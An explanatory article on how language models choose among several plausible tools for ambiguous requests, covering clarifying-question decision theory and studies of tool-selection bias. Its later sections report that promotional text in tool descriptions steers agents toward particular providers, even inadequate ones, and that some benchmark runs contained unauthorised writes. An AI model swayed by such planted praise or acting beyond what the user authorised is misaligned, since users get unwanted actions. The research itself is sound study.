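# Ambiguous user requests and how language models choose among several plausible tools

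## What an ambiguous request is and how a model chooses a tool

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text. To do anything else, such as look up a share price or send an email, they use tools, which are functions that other software runs when the model outputs a call to them. A request is ambiguous when two or more of the available tools could reasonably fit it. For example, "Keep track of Apple for me" is ambiguous if the available tools include `get_stock_price`, `create_note`, `get_news` and `search`.

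The example comes from *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used it in trials meant to switch a model from one tool to another. The paper's list has fifteen tools, and those four could all plausibly fit the request. The first would return a share price, the second would save a reminder to follow the company, the third would fetch headlines, and the search could return a mix of information. None of them does exactly what the user asked, because tracking is ongoing and each of these functions runs once. The user presumably wants one of them, or something close to it, but the request doesn't specify which.

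Whether a request is ambiguous depends on the tool list as much as on the wording. If `create_note` is the only tool listed, the same sentence leaves the model nothing to choose between. Earlier messages matter too. Someone who has just asked what their ten Apple shares are worth probably wants the price. The word "reasonable" matters in the definition because a general search tool fits almost any request. Wu and colleagues counted `search` among the plausible tools for four of their six ambiguous requests, including "Help me with dinner tonight".

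### From the request to the call

*What Are Tools Anyway?*, a survey by Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), defines a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model, where the model generates the call and its arguments. The model itself only writes text. Anthropic's developer guide for Claude, *How tool use works*, states that the model never runs anything on its own.

Before a model chooses a tool, the application sends the model's provider the user's message and a definition of each tool. Each definition contains the tool's name, a plain-language description and its parameters (the values the tool needs). The provider's software turns these definitions into text and adds them to the prompt. According to *Function calling*, OpenAI's guide for the GPT models, they go into the system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), in a syntax the models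 were trained on. The template in Anthropic's *Define tools* contains, in order, a sentence about the available tools, formatting rules, the tool definitions and the developer's instructions. The prompt doesn't include the code behind a tool, so if `get_news` covers only sport and its description omits this, the model can't find out before calling it.

Wang and colleagues put the number of tools that fit comfortably in a prompt at around five to ten. With hundreds of tools, a separate retrieval program has to pick out the most relevant ones. OpenAI now suggests starting each turn with fewer than 20 tools, as a soft limit, and offers a search tool that lets the model load more. Retrieval can settle an ambiguity before the model chooses a tool. If the retriever matches "Apple" to financial tools, `create_note` never reaches the prompt, so the model can't call it or mention it in a question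 to the user.

Wu and colleagues' experiments use a very bare version of the prompt. Cut down to four tools, with invented parameter names, it looks roughly like this:

```
get_stock_price(ticker)
create_note(text)
get_news(topic)
search(query)

Keep track of Apple for me

{"tool": "
```

The prompt's last line is the beginning of a tool call, and the model continues from the quotation mark. A finished call might read `{"tool": "get_stock_price", "args": {"ticker": "AAPL"}}`. Because the prompt has already opened the call, a model in these experiments can only name a tool and can't ask what the user meant. Commercial systems normally let the model ask. The set-up therefore works well for studying which tool a model picks, but it is a poor guide to whether the same model would have asked in a real product.

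The model reads and writes text, including the tool's name, in tokens, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Each new token depends on all the text before it. On Wu and colleagues' list, `get_stock_price`, `get_news`, `get_weather` and `get_directions` all begin with the token "get". Once the model has written "get" in response to the Apple request, it can no longer choose the note or the search, but it can still choose the share price or the news. An experimenter who checks only the first token cannot tell those two apart, so it matters whether a study counts a choice by first token or by full name.

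A model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers called the hidden state for every token position. In Gemma 3 4B, each list has 2,560 numbers. The hidden state at the top layer and last position determines the probabilities for the next token. In the prompt above, the last position is the quotation mark and the next token starts a tool name, so researchers who want to read or alter the choice of tool mostly look at that position.

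A model writes the tool's name before the arguments, and the arguments largely follow from the name. Wu and colleagues tested this by writing a different tool's name into the prompt and letting the model continue. On Gemma 3 4B, the arguments fitted the substituted tool in 70% of 30 trials, compared with 87% when the model chose the tool itself. On Qwen 3 4B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, the figures were 27% and 60%, so the substituted name often failed to produce matching arguments. Still, when a model names the wrong tool, the arguments will often fit that tool, which makes the mistake hard to see from the call alone.

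*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, explains that special formatting tokens often separate the call from ordinary prose. The model then stops generating while the surrounding software runs the function and inserts the output into the text. Next, the model either replies to the user or makes another call. A turn may contain no calls, one, or several.

### Four cases that are easy to confuse

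The Apple request is a case of **tools that serve different goals**. So is "I need to prepare for my meeting", from the same set of requests, which could call for a calendar entry, a note or an email. The right tool depends on the user's intention, which has to come from the earlier conversation or the user's reply to a question. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark for agents (models that carry out tasks through tools), requires a clarifying question on its ambiguous tasks before any write, meaning any action that changes something. Limiting this rule to writes is sensible, because looking up a share price that nobody wanted does little harm and the user can ask again.

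**Equivalent tools** would serve the request equally well. If the list contains `get_weather` and `fetch_weather`, and both return the same forecast, the model can correctly use either to answer "Will it rain in Oslo?" Asking the user which one to use would only confuse them. Equivalent tools are more likely to cause problems in scoring, since a test that accepts only one of the two names will mark a correct call as an error.

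**Near-synonymous tools** have similar names or descriptions but different effects, such as `send_email` and `send_message`. The request may be clear. "Email Dana the agenda" calls for `send_email`, and a model that calls `send_message` has failed to distinguish the two tools. "Let Dana know I'm running late" fits both, so the model needs a clue from the conversation or an answer from the user. Wu and colleagues put the weather pair and the email pair into one set of near-synonyms, which makes sense for measuring how similar two tools look inside a model. The pairs should be separated when judging mistakes, because swapping one weather function for the other does no harm, while using the wrong channel may send the agenda to the wrong people.

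Developers can reduce such confusion when they write the tool list. Anthropic advises including the service's name in the tool's name, as in `slack_send_message`, and merging related tools into one with an "action" parameter. Merging shortens the list but moves part of the choice into an argument, where a wrong value can do the same damage as a wrong tool.

The fourth case is **a clear tool with a missing argument**. "What's the weather?" points to the weather tool but leaves out the location. The model should take the location from the conversation if it is there and ask for it otherwise. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the company's larger Opus models are much more likely to notice the gap and ask, while its Sonnet models may fill in a value such as New York. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark on when agents should hold back from acting, also distinguishes missing parameters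 from ambiguous specifications.

Linguists make a similar distinction. In *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024) separate ambiguous sentences, which have several readings, from underspecified ones, which may have a single reading with a gap in it. For example, "Don't spend too much" leaves open what not to spend. The weather question has a similar gap, so a model should ask "Which city?" The Apple request has several readings, so the model should ask something closer to "Do you want the share price, the news, or a reminder?"

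### What a model can do with an ambiguous request

The simplest response is to call one tool and present the result as though the request had been clear. Older models did something comparable with plain text. Wildenburg and colleagues found that models up to Llama 2 and Mistral 7B interpreted underspecified sentences much as they interpreted the fuller versions, with little sign of uncertainty. Those models are several generations old and most were not trained to follow instructions, so the result is not evidence about current systems.

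A model can also choose a tool and state its assumption, as in "I've taken this to mean the share price; I can save a note instead." The user can read this in a few seconds and correct it if needed. This works well for lookups. For an email, the user needs to see the assumption before the email is sent, because it cannot be recalled afterward. Anthropic reports that Claude often comments on what it is about to do before it calls a tool, though in an automated system the call may run before anyone reads the comment.

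Benchmarks tend to treat a clarifying question as the correct response to an ambiguous request, but models ask one only part of the time. Asking has a practical drawback. In the loop that Anthropic recommends to developers, the program continues only while the model's replies contain tool calls. A question contains none, so the program stops, as it would after a finished answer. This is the right behavior in a chat, but an unattended overnight job ends there unless the developer has planned for it.

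A model may also answer without a tool, for instance by describing Apple's history. Anthropic describes direct answers as the normal behaviour for stable knowledge, creative tasks and conversation, but such an answer to the Apple request would not do what the user asked. The model may also decline, which is defensible if no tool on the list can monitor a company over time and the model says so. A refusal without an explanation would help the user less than a clarifying question.

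A model can also call several plausible tools in the same turn. If the user might want either the share price or the news, the model might fetch both and let the user take what they need. This uses few extra resources and often works well for lookups, but it is worse than guessing when the tools take actions. If a request could mean either emailing a client or moving a meeting, a model that does both will probably have done at least one thing the user did not want.

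Developers sometimes narrow these options unintentionally. Both OpenAI and Anthropic offer a setting that requires the model to call a tool. When this setting is on, Anthropic's software writes the opening of the reply for most Claude models, so the model cannot explain anything before the call, even when its instructions ask it to. Unless one of the tools lets it ask the user a question, the model has to guess without comment.

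### Silent mis-routing

Silent mis-routing means calling a tool the user did not want, with no error and no notice that the request could be read another way. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an assistant can send emails, schedule meetings and search contacts. A user asks it to "follow up with the client about tomorrow's meeting". The assistant emails a polite reminder, but the user wanted to move the meeting. The user misses the meeting even though every function worked correctly.

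A call that fails with an error is much easier to deal with than a well-formed call to the wrong tool. If the model names a tool that does not exist or leaves out a required value, the software can reject the call and return an error, and the model can try again. The developer can also count these failures in the logs. OpenAI recommends a "strict" setting that forces arguments to match the tool's declared format, which prevents many malformed calls but does not stop the model from choosing the wrong tool.

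The definition excludes some similar cases. If a model states an assumption that turns out to be wrong, the mistake is not silent. Choosing either of two equivalent weather services is not a mistake. A model can also choose the right tool but fill in the wrong value, such as New York for a user in Leeds. That mistake can be just as silent, but it needs a different remedy because the model has to find a fact rather than choose between goals.

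A run can complete its task and still include unwanted calls. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports 1,477 runs that reached their goal on unambiguous tasks, 60 of which (4.1%) also contained an unauthorised write. A check on the goal alone would have passed all 60. Those runs took extra actions alongside a correct result, rather than using the wrong tool in place of the right one. Mis-routing can't be identified just from a log of which tool ran and what it returned. For the Apple request, the log would contain an accurate share price whether or not the user wanted one. To call the choice wrong, someone needs to know what the user meant, either by asking them or, in an experiment, by fixing the intended reading in advance.

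## When a model should ask instead of choosing

A clarifying question costs the user a little time whenever the model asks it. A wrong call usually costs more, but it happens only some of the time. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, compares the two by multiplying each cost by its probability. Suppose the likeliest tool is the right one with probability p, a wrong call costs L and a question costs c. Calling the tool then has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. If the answer is sure to settle what the user meant, the model should ask when

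(1 − p)L > c

The model should ask when p, the probability that its chosen call is right, is below 1 − c/L, where c is the time a question takes the user and L is the time a wrong call wastes. Any other unit works too, as long as c and L share it. If a wrong call wastes twenty times as much time as a question takes, the model needs to be at least 95% sure before it acts, but 50% is enough if the call wastes only twice as much.

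The model should never ask when a wrong call would inconvenience the user less than a question. This covers equivalent tools, where picking either one does no harm, and most lookups, where an unwanted result takes about as long to read as a question. Stating the assumption behind a call further reduces the inconvenience if it is wrong.

### When mistakes have different costs

The formula treats every wrong call as equally bad, which is rarely true when one tool takes an action and another only prepares it. Suppose a user writes "Get back to Dana about the contract", and the assistant can either send an email or save a draft. The user wants the email sent with probability 0.6 and wants a draft to check with probability 0.4. Sending the email when the user wanted a draft has a loss of 20, because nobody can unsend it. Saving a draft when the user wanted the email sent has a loss of 1, because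 the user only has to press "send". Asking the user also has a loss of 1.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the user wants an email sent and a 40% chance that they want only a draft. Sending the email by mistake has a loss of 20, saving a draft by mistake has a loss of 1, and asking has a loss of 1. The expected loss is 0.4 × 20 = 8 for sending and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for drafting, so the model should save the draft, even though the user probably wants the email sent. The simple formula compares asking only with the most likely tool, so it would have the model ask, because 8 is more than 1. When the losses are unequal, the model has to calculate the expected loss for every tool and ask only if the lowest is still greater than the loss from asking.

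Small changes to the numbers change the best choice:

| Situation | Send | Draft | Ask | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 8 | 0.6 | 1 | Draft |
| An unwanted draft costs 3 | 8 | 1.8 | 1 | Ask |
| A question costs 0.5 | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Ask |
| The user wants it sent with probability 0.97 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 1 | Send |

With the original penalties, asking is never the best choice, because saving a draft when the user wanted the email sent is no worse than asking a question. The penalty for that draft could easily be 3 if the assistant says nothing and the user finds the unsent email a day later. Asking is then best when the probability that the user wants the email sent is between about 0.33 and 0.95. If the assistant says "I've saved a draft, tell me if you want it sent", the penalty falls back to about 1 and drafting is again better than asking.

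The rule in *Task Success Is Not Enough* is to ask a question before any write on an ambiguous task. This is easier to check than an expected cost. But saving a draft is also a write, so an assistant that followed the rule would ask a question in the case in the table's first row, where saving a draft serves the user better.

### What an answer is worth

A question can be worth at most the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), which is the expected loss from the best choice now minus the expected loss if the model knew exactly what the user wanted. With the original email numbers, the best choice now has an expected loss of 0.6, and knowing the user's wish would reduce that to zero, so the EVPI is 0.6. If asking adds a loss of 1, the question isn't worth asking, however well the model phrases it. When an unwanted draft has a loss of 3, the EVPI rises to 1.8 and the question is worth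 asking.

Even when a model knows exactly what the user wants, it may have no tool that can do it. If the user in the Apple example wants an alert whenever the price moves, a question would let the assistant explain that it can't send one, but none of the calls would be right.

*CLEAT* (2026), a paper on training agents to clarify, cites 1966 work by Howard for the principle of weighing the benefit of information against what it takes to get it. A related measure, expected information gain, leaves out the consequences of having the information. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the average drop in entropy (a measure of uncertainty) about the user's goal after the user answers. The two approaches can give different results. If a user is equally likely to have either of two equivalent weather services in mind,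 asking which one yields a full bit of information, but the answer does not improve the result.

### Applying the idea to tools and arguments

Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, use EVPI to decide which question an agent should ask and when it should stop asking. They start from candidate calls, each of which is a tool with values for its arguments and gaps where the user hasn't given a value. Each candidate has a score for how likely it is to be the call the user wants. The value of a question is then

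EVPI(question) = expected top score after the answer − top score now

In the Apple request, four tools score 0.25 each. Asking "Do you want the share price, a note, the news or a search?" would raise the top score to 1, so that question is worth 0.75. If the model asks "Do you want the share price?" instead, the user says yes a quarter of the time and the top score becomes 1. Otherwise, three tools remain at one third each. The expected top score is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5, so this question is worth 0.25, a third as much as the one that lists the options.

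The score of a tool call is the product of the scores of its arguments. An argument with a known value scores 1, one with n possible values scores 1/n, and an open-ended one scores 0.0001. Suri and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to call "Alex from work". The contacts list has two people called Alex, but only one has a work number, so just one value is possible and the assistant has no reason to ask.

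Their system, SAGE-Agent, works in a loop. A language model proposes candidate calls, and if one scores above a threshold, the agent runs it. If none does, the model writes several possible questions, and the agent computes the value of each, minus a penalty for asking about the same argument again. It asks the user the best question and uses the reply to narrow the possible argument values. The agent stops asking when the best remaining question is worth less than a tenth of the top score, or when it reaches its question limit.

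This design handles missing arguments better than ambiguity between tools. Suri and colleagues assume that all tools are equally likely at the start, so an earlier message about the user's shares wouldn't make the share price tool more likely. The theory rescales the scores to add up to 1, but the agent also skips this step and compares the raw product with the threshold. A call with no gaps has a raw product of 1 however many other tools fit. For the Apple request, `get_stock_price("AAPL")` and `get_news("Apple")` would both score 1, so the published procedure would run one of them without asking.

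The researchers' benchmark, ClarifyBench, couldn't reveal this problem because its ambiguous requests mostly concern arguments. It has 92 tools for documents, vehicles, share trading, travel and files. For the document tasks, the researchers hid up to three arguments of a working call and had GPT-4o write requests that left them out. For the other tasks, they took requests with unclear parameters from an existing benchmark. A language model that knew the intended result simulated the user.

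With GPT-4o running the agent, SAGE-Agent got 59.7% of calls on ambiguous requests fully right. The best competing method, which gave the agent extra information about the tools' formats, reached 55.7%, and a standard agent with a tool for asking questions reached 42.9%. SAGE-Agent chose the right tool 86.0% of the time, compared with 79.8% and 70.4% for the other two. It asked 1.39 questions per task, while they asked 2.56 and 2.68. The abstract reports a relative gain in coverage of 7–39%, which amounts to 4–17 percentage points.

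SAGE-Agent made better calls with fewer questions, but it still asked more than it needed to. It asked 1.08 questions per task on requests that already contained all the necessary details, when the ideal is none. Raising the penalty for repetition from zero to the chosen setting cut questions by 18–27% and changed the accuracy measures by less than 3%. GPT-4o is an old model, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT in February 2026 according to its *Model Release Notes*, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to current systems.

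### How well the assumptions hold

The rule needs a probability that matches how often the model is right, which the model's stated confidence may not do. The error matters most when the stakes are high. Suppose a wrong email is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary question. A model that is right 97% of the time should send the email. But if models with a stated confidence of 97% are right only 85% of the time, sending is on average three times as bad as asking. Precision matters much less in the middle of the range. If an unwanted draft is three times as bad as a question, the model should ask at either a 50% or an 80% chance that the draft is unwanted.

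The model also has to estimate how likely it is to have understood the request, which is separate from how likely a call is to work. It can be certain that `get_stock_price` will return the correct price and still be very unsure whether the user wants a price. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent rate its uncertainty about the request before it acts and its confidence in the action afterward. On the first scale, 0 means that the request settles every detail, and 0.5 means that the agent would be guessing at a preference the user probably has. These ratings can help an agent decide when to be careful, but they aren't probabilities, so they can't simply replace p in the formula. Suri and colleagues count possible values instead of relying on stated confidence. However, a language model still proposes the candidate calls, and if it misses the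 reading that the user meant, that reading gets no score.

The harm from a wrong call is at least as hard to estimate. Suri and colleagues count every wrong call as the same loss, so a question that separates two calls with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 is worth 0.4 whether the mistake would send an email to a client or fetch the wrong headlines. They penalize questions only for repetition, so the first question about any argument carries no penalty. The harm from a wrong email depends on who receives it and what it contains, and the tool's description includes neither. A developer could still sort tools into lookups, actions that the user can undo and actions that nobody can undo, which would be enough to handle the email example correctly.

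Some evidence suggests that people don't mind answering questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), 388 participants conveyed their preferences to GPT-4 in different ways. Participants reported that answering the model's questions took less effort than writing out their preferences or labelling examples. But the researchers paid them to spend five minutes on the task. Someone who has typed one line and wants a quick result may find a question more annoying, and the study didn't measure how much questions disrupt other work.

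The penalty for asking rises sharply when the user has left. Suppose the reply to Dana has to go out tonight and the user won't see a question until morning, which raises the penalty for asking to 10. Writing a draft still has the lowest penalty if the assistant has a drafting tool. Without one, the assistant would follow the rule and send the email even though it is only 60% sure of its guess, because a 40% chance of a penalty of 20 averages 8, which is less than 10. Few users would accept that, which suggests that 20 was too low a penalty for a wrong email.

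The value of a question also depends on how often users answer it clearly. If they do so only half the time, and the model otherwise acts as it would have without asking, the question is worth half the EVPI. In the second row of the table, this lowers its value from 1.8 to 0.9, which is too low to justify asking, so the model should just save the draft.

Badly chosen questions can achieve little. Deng and colleagues added a small model that could put questions to a simulated user while an agent worked on retail and airline tasks. Before training, the small model stepped in 4.2 times per task on average, and the agent succeeded on 14.9% of tasks, compared with 15.4% without questions. The test had only 165 tasks, so the drop is too small to show that the questions did harm, but they brought no benefit. After training, the small model stepped in 1.3 times per task and success rose to 17.8%.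 In this set-up, the small model can ask a question only after a tool has returned a result, which would be too late if the tool had already sent an email.

For training, Deng and colleagues used a simulated user who gave details only in reply to specific, relevant questions. If the simulated user had volunteered more, the small model could have earned its reward by asking a vague question and being told the whole goal. Real users differ in how much they volunteer and in what they know, so *Asking What Matters* (2026), a paper on software tasks, examines both which missing information affects the result and which questions users can answer. A user may not know which of two database tools is appropriate but can probably say whether to keep the old records.

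### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, listed asking clarifying questions when necessary as a default behaviour (OpenAI, *Introducing the Model Spec*). The October 2025 version says models should consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and ask "as appropriate", which leaves the model to decide when a question is warranted (OpenAI, *Model Spec*, 2025). Its example is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". The guidance fits the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) well, since an answer has value only if it could change what the model does.

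The same document partly addresses how to estimate p. When it is unclear whether a user is following up or changing the subject, OpenAI wants the model to lean toward treating the earlier context as still relevant, while considering cues such as the time between messages. If the user making the Apple request had just been discussing their shares, the model would favour the share price, which is a more realistic starting point than treating all the tools as equally likely.

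OpenAI says the model should take extra care with actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file. In September 2025 it added that agents should minimise and disclose irreversible actions, prefer reversible approaches and stay within the scope the user has agreed to. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec twice since October 2025, and its summaries of those revisions mention no change to this guidance.

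A preference for reversible approaches favors drafting the email instead of sending it, and moving the files on the cluttered desktop into a folder instead of deleting them. The decision rule departs from this preference when the user's wish is almost certain. If the probability that the user wants the email sent is 0.97, sending has the lowest expected loss, and a user who wrote "send it now" would have good reason to complain about a draft. OpenAI's principle about scope supports sending in that case, because the user has explicitly agreed to it.

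*Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its models, generally favours good judgement over strict rules and decision procedures. It makes an exception where mistakes are so serious that predictability becomes critical. A formula for when to ask is itself a decision procedure, so by Anthropic's reasoning, a firm requirement to check with the user makes more sense before deleting files than before looking up a share price. The decision rule gives the same result, because L is large in the first case and close to zero in the second.

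Anthropic also warns against hedging everything or refusing whenever there is doubt. A model that asked before every lookup would have a similar fault, even though each question might look careful on its own. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

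## Experiments with tools that do the same job

Equivalent tools are useful to researchers because the user's goal can't explain a preference between them. If a model keeps calling the same one of five equivalent weather services, the cause must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the service's description, its place in the list or the model's training. The same influences could determine which tool the model picks when a request is ambiguous, and the user may then get the wrong one.

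*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models in this way. The researchers took their tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace where developers sell access to services. They grouped services with similar descriptions, had GPT-4 flag any that couldn't do their group's task, and then checked the groups by hand. This gave them ten groups of five equivalent services, for tasks such as forecasting the weather, identifying the language of a text and finding the coordinates of an address. For each group, GPT-4 wrote 100 requests that all five services could handle, and the researchers removed any that favoured one provider.

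Each model received every request five times, and the researchers rotated the list of services by one place each time. A list that began as A, B, C, D, E became B, C, D, E, A, and so on, until each service had occupied each position once. The rotation distinguishes a model that favours service A from one that picks whichever service is listed first. The model wrote brief reasoning before choosing and could make at most one call.

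### Measuring an uneven choice

An even choice among five services would give each of them 20% of the calls. Blankenstein and colleagues measure how far a model departs from this with the total variation distance, which is the share of calls that would have to go to a different service to make the split even. For K services with shares P₁ to P_K, it is

distance = ½ × (|P₁ − 1/K| + … + |P_K − 1/K|)

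The factor of one half corrects for counting each misplaced call twice, once for the service with too many calls and once for the service with too few.

Suppose the five tools' shares of the calls are 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. An even share is 0.2, so the first is 0.4 above it and the other four are each 0.1 below it. These differences add up to 0.8, and the distance is half that, 0.4. This means 40% of the calls would have to move from the first tool to the others to make the shares equal.

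The researchers calculate this distance once for services and once for positions in the list. A model that always takes the first tool calls each service in one rotation out of five, so its service bias is 0. But all its calls go to one position, so its position bias is ½ × (0.8 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.8, the maximum for five tools. A model that always calls the same service has a service bias of 0.8 and a position bias of 0.

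The combined bias is the average of the two bias scores. It is 0.4 for both of these models, even though their choices are completely predictable. Blankenstein and colleagues interpret combined scores of 0.3 to 0.4 as meaning that roughly 30–40% of the choices would have to move. This interpretation understates the problem for a model with only one of the two biases, because averaging halves its score.

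| Model | Service bias | Position bias | Combined bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

The oldest of these models, GPT-3.5-turbo and ToolLLaMA, date from 2023, and the newest, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, dates from September 2025. None of them chose anywhere near evenly among the tools. In the group of tools for finding coordinates, every model sent most of its calls to a single service, and some services got ten times as many calls as others.

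Position mattered more in groups where no service stood out, probably because a model with a strong preference for one service will choose it wherever it is listed. The design also accounts for part of the pattern, because each service appears once in each position, so a model that always calls the same service must have a position bias of zero.

GPT-4.1 mini, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen3 235B also mostly favoured the same services, while the preferences of GPT-3.5-turbo and ToolLLaMA differed more. Traffic in a marketplace would therefore not even out just because customers used models from different companies. Providers paid per request stand to lose the most from this imbalance. It harms users only if the popular service is slower, less accurate or more expensive than the others.

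Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, from 0 to 2 slightly lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's combined bias, from about 0.350 to 0.285. Larger versions of Qwen3 were less biased than smaller ones. Blankenstein and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5-turbo three versions of the system prompt: the original, a light rewording and one with a different structure. The changes sometimes altered which service the model favoured, and in a few groups they changed the shares drastically, but no version produced an even split. The test shows that the choice is sensitive to phrasing, but not whether a model would follow a direct instruction to treat all providers equally.

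### Position in the list

The effect of position is easiest to see when the tools are identical. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two copies of the same tool, differing only in the 1 or 2 added to the name. GPT-4.1 used the first copy correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. It sometimes called both, so the two figures add up to more than its overall success rate of 81.0%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, never used the second copy correctly.

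Newer models also tend to choose the tool listed first. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested five models in August and September 2026, including GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting applications to tools from outside developers. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, all five models chose the first one at least 92% of the time. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) ran a similar test with identical listings and two smaller OpenAI models, which chose the first tool 72 percentage points more often.

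| Test | Model | First tool | Second tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical tools (Faghih and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | 80.2% | 13.6% |
| Identical tools (Faghih and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | 76.7% | 0% |
| Identical listings (Wang) | GPT-5.4 nano and mini | about 86% | about 14% |
| Two neutral listings (Wang) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 79% |
| Different names only (Li and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 0% |

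The table shows opposite results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which mostly chose the second tool in Wang's test and always chose the first in the test by Li and colleagues. The two tests used different tasks and wording, so a model's preference for a position probably depends on the set-up. A developer who measures that preference with one tool list may not find it with another.

Li and colleagues ran their models with step-by-step reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, which may have made the order matter more. But reasoning doesn't necessarily remove the effect. The models in *BiasBusters* wrote a short chain of thought before each choice and still had large position biases.

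Position has much less influence when the request gives the model a reason to choose one tool over another. Li and colleagues offered five models two email tools, only one of which had a field for copying in another person. When the request didn't mention a copy, the models chose the first tool at least 81% of the time. When it did, all five chose the tool with the extra field in every valid trial, even if it came second. In Wang's test, GPT-5.4 nano's preference for a position disappeared when only one tool covered the region the user had asked about.

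Wu and colleagues found the same with clear requests. Their instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters chose the right tool almost every time, regardless of its position in the list, but occasionally erred when a long name came last. This result is consistent with the models' hidden state, where the tool's identity accounted for four to five times as much of the variation as its position did.

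An ambiguous request gives the model less information for choosing a tool than a clear one does. The order in which the tools are listed could therefore determine whether someone who asks an assistant to keep track of Apple gets a share price or a note. These experiments don't test that directly, because either tool would usually have satisfied the user. A developer can easily check it by sending the same ambiguous request several times, with the tools in a different order each time.

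### Names, descriptions and parameters

To find out which parts of a tool's entry affect selection, Blankenstein and colleagues replaced some of them with random text and measured how many of the models' choices shifted to another tool. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, scrambling both the descriptions and the parameter text shifted 45% of the choices on average. Scrambling only the description of the most popular service in each group shifted 42%, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular services shifted 34%. Changes to names had smaller and less predictable effects, and scrambling the parameter text alone had the least effect. GPT-3.5-turbo's choices shifted less overall, but descriptions also had the most effect on them.

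These averages hide large differences between groups. In one group, swapping the two descriptions also swapped the services' popularity. In another, the least popular service gained only a little, while services the researchers hadn't changed gained or lost calls. In a third, almost nothing changed. A good description can evidently increase calls to a service, but the effect also depends on the competing services.

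The models still didn't choose evenly when the researchers scrambled the descriptions and parameter text to remove their meaning. Gemini's distance from an even split rose from 0.365 with the real text to about 0.42. Some of its preference must come from what the researchers left unchanged, or from associations that a reader of the list would not guess.

Simple features of the services predict poorly which one a model chooses. Blankenstein and colleagues recorded seven features of each of the 50 services, including its age, the length of its description, the number of promotional words and how closely the text matched the requests. In a linear regression, these features explained from 14% of the variation in popularity for GPT-4.1 mini (R² = 0.143) to 39% for ToolLLaMA (R² = 0.387). The lower figure is about what chance would produce, since with 50 services, seven features unrelated to popularity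 would be expected to explain about 7/49, or 14%, of the variation.

The abstract of *BiasBusters* names similarity between the request and the tool's text as the strongest driver of selection, but the correlations behind this are modest. The correlation between a service's popularity and the similarity of its description to the request was 0.41 for Qwen and 0.33 for Gemini, but only 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini, which is indistinguishable from chance. The scrambling tests are better evidence that descriptions matter, because the researchers changed the text themselves and the models' choices changed.

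Faghih and colleagues tested specific edits by adding a sentence to one of two otherwise identical tools. They ran each case in both orders to cancel out the effect of position. When the sentence called the tool the most effective one for the job and urged its use, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. The averages across ten models were 81.8% and 7.3%. A claim that the developers actively maintained the tool also had a large effect on GPT-4.1 (79.7% against 18.6%). An example of how to use the tool, which could help a model fill in the arguments, made much less difference (47.3% against 41.9%).

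The effect of an edit depended on the model. When the edited description named Google as the developer, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool in 66.7% of cases and the original in 46.5%, but the same edit had no effect on Qwen2.5-7B. Even the strongest edit left GPT-4.1's overall success rate at 78.9%, so users got a correct call about as often as before, but the edits changed which provider received it. Many providers earn money from each call, so some have a motive to write descriptions that attract models rather than inform them.

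Praise can do more harm when the tools aren't quite equivalent. Wang found that adding praise with no facts about what a tool could do raised its share of choices by 44 percentage points with GPT-5.4 nano and 43 with GPT-5.4 mini. He then praised tools whose numerical limits were too low for the task, such as an email tool that could reach only 3 of 120 recipients. Nano chose the inadequate tool 51% of the time with praise, compared with 16% without it. Praise never led either model to choose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. However, Wang separated numerical limits from region and language limits only after seeing the data, and both models are small, so the difference needs to be tested again.

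A model sometimes has good reason to prefer one description over another. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a server with a clear and accurate description was chosen over equivalent servers 72% of the time, compared with 20% under an even split. If the model can't see a tool's code, a good description is a sensible reason to trust the tool. Rewriting poor descriptions can also reduce errors when the tools do different things.

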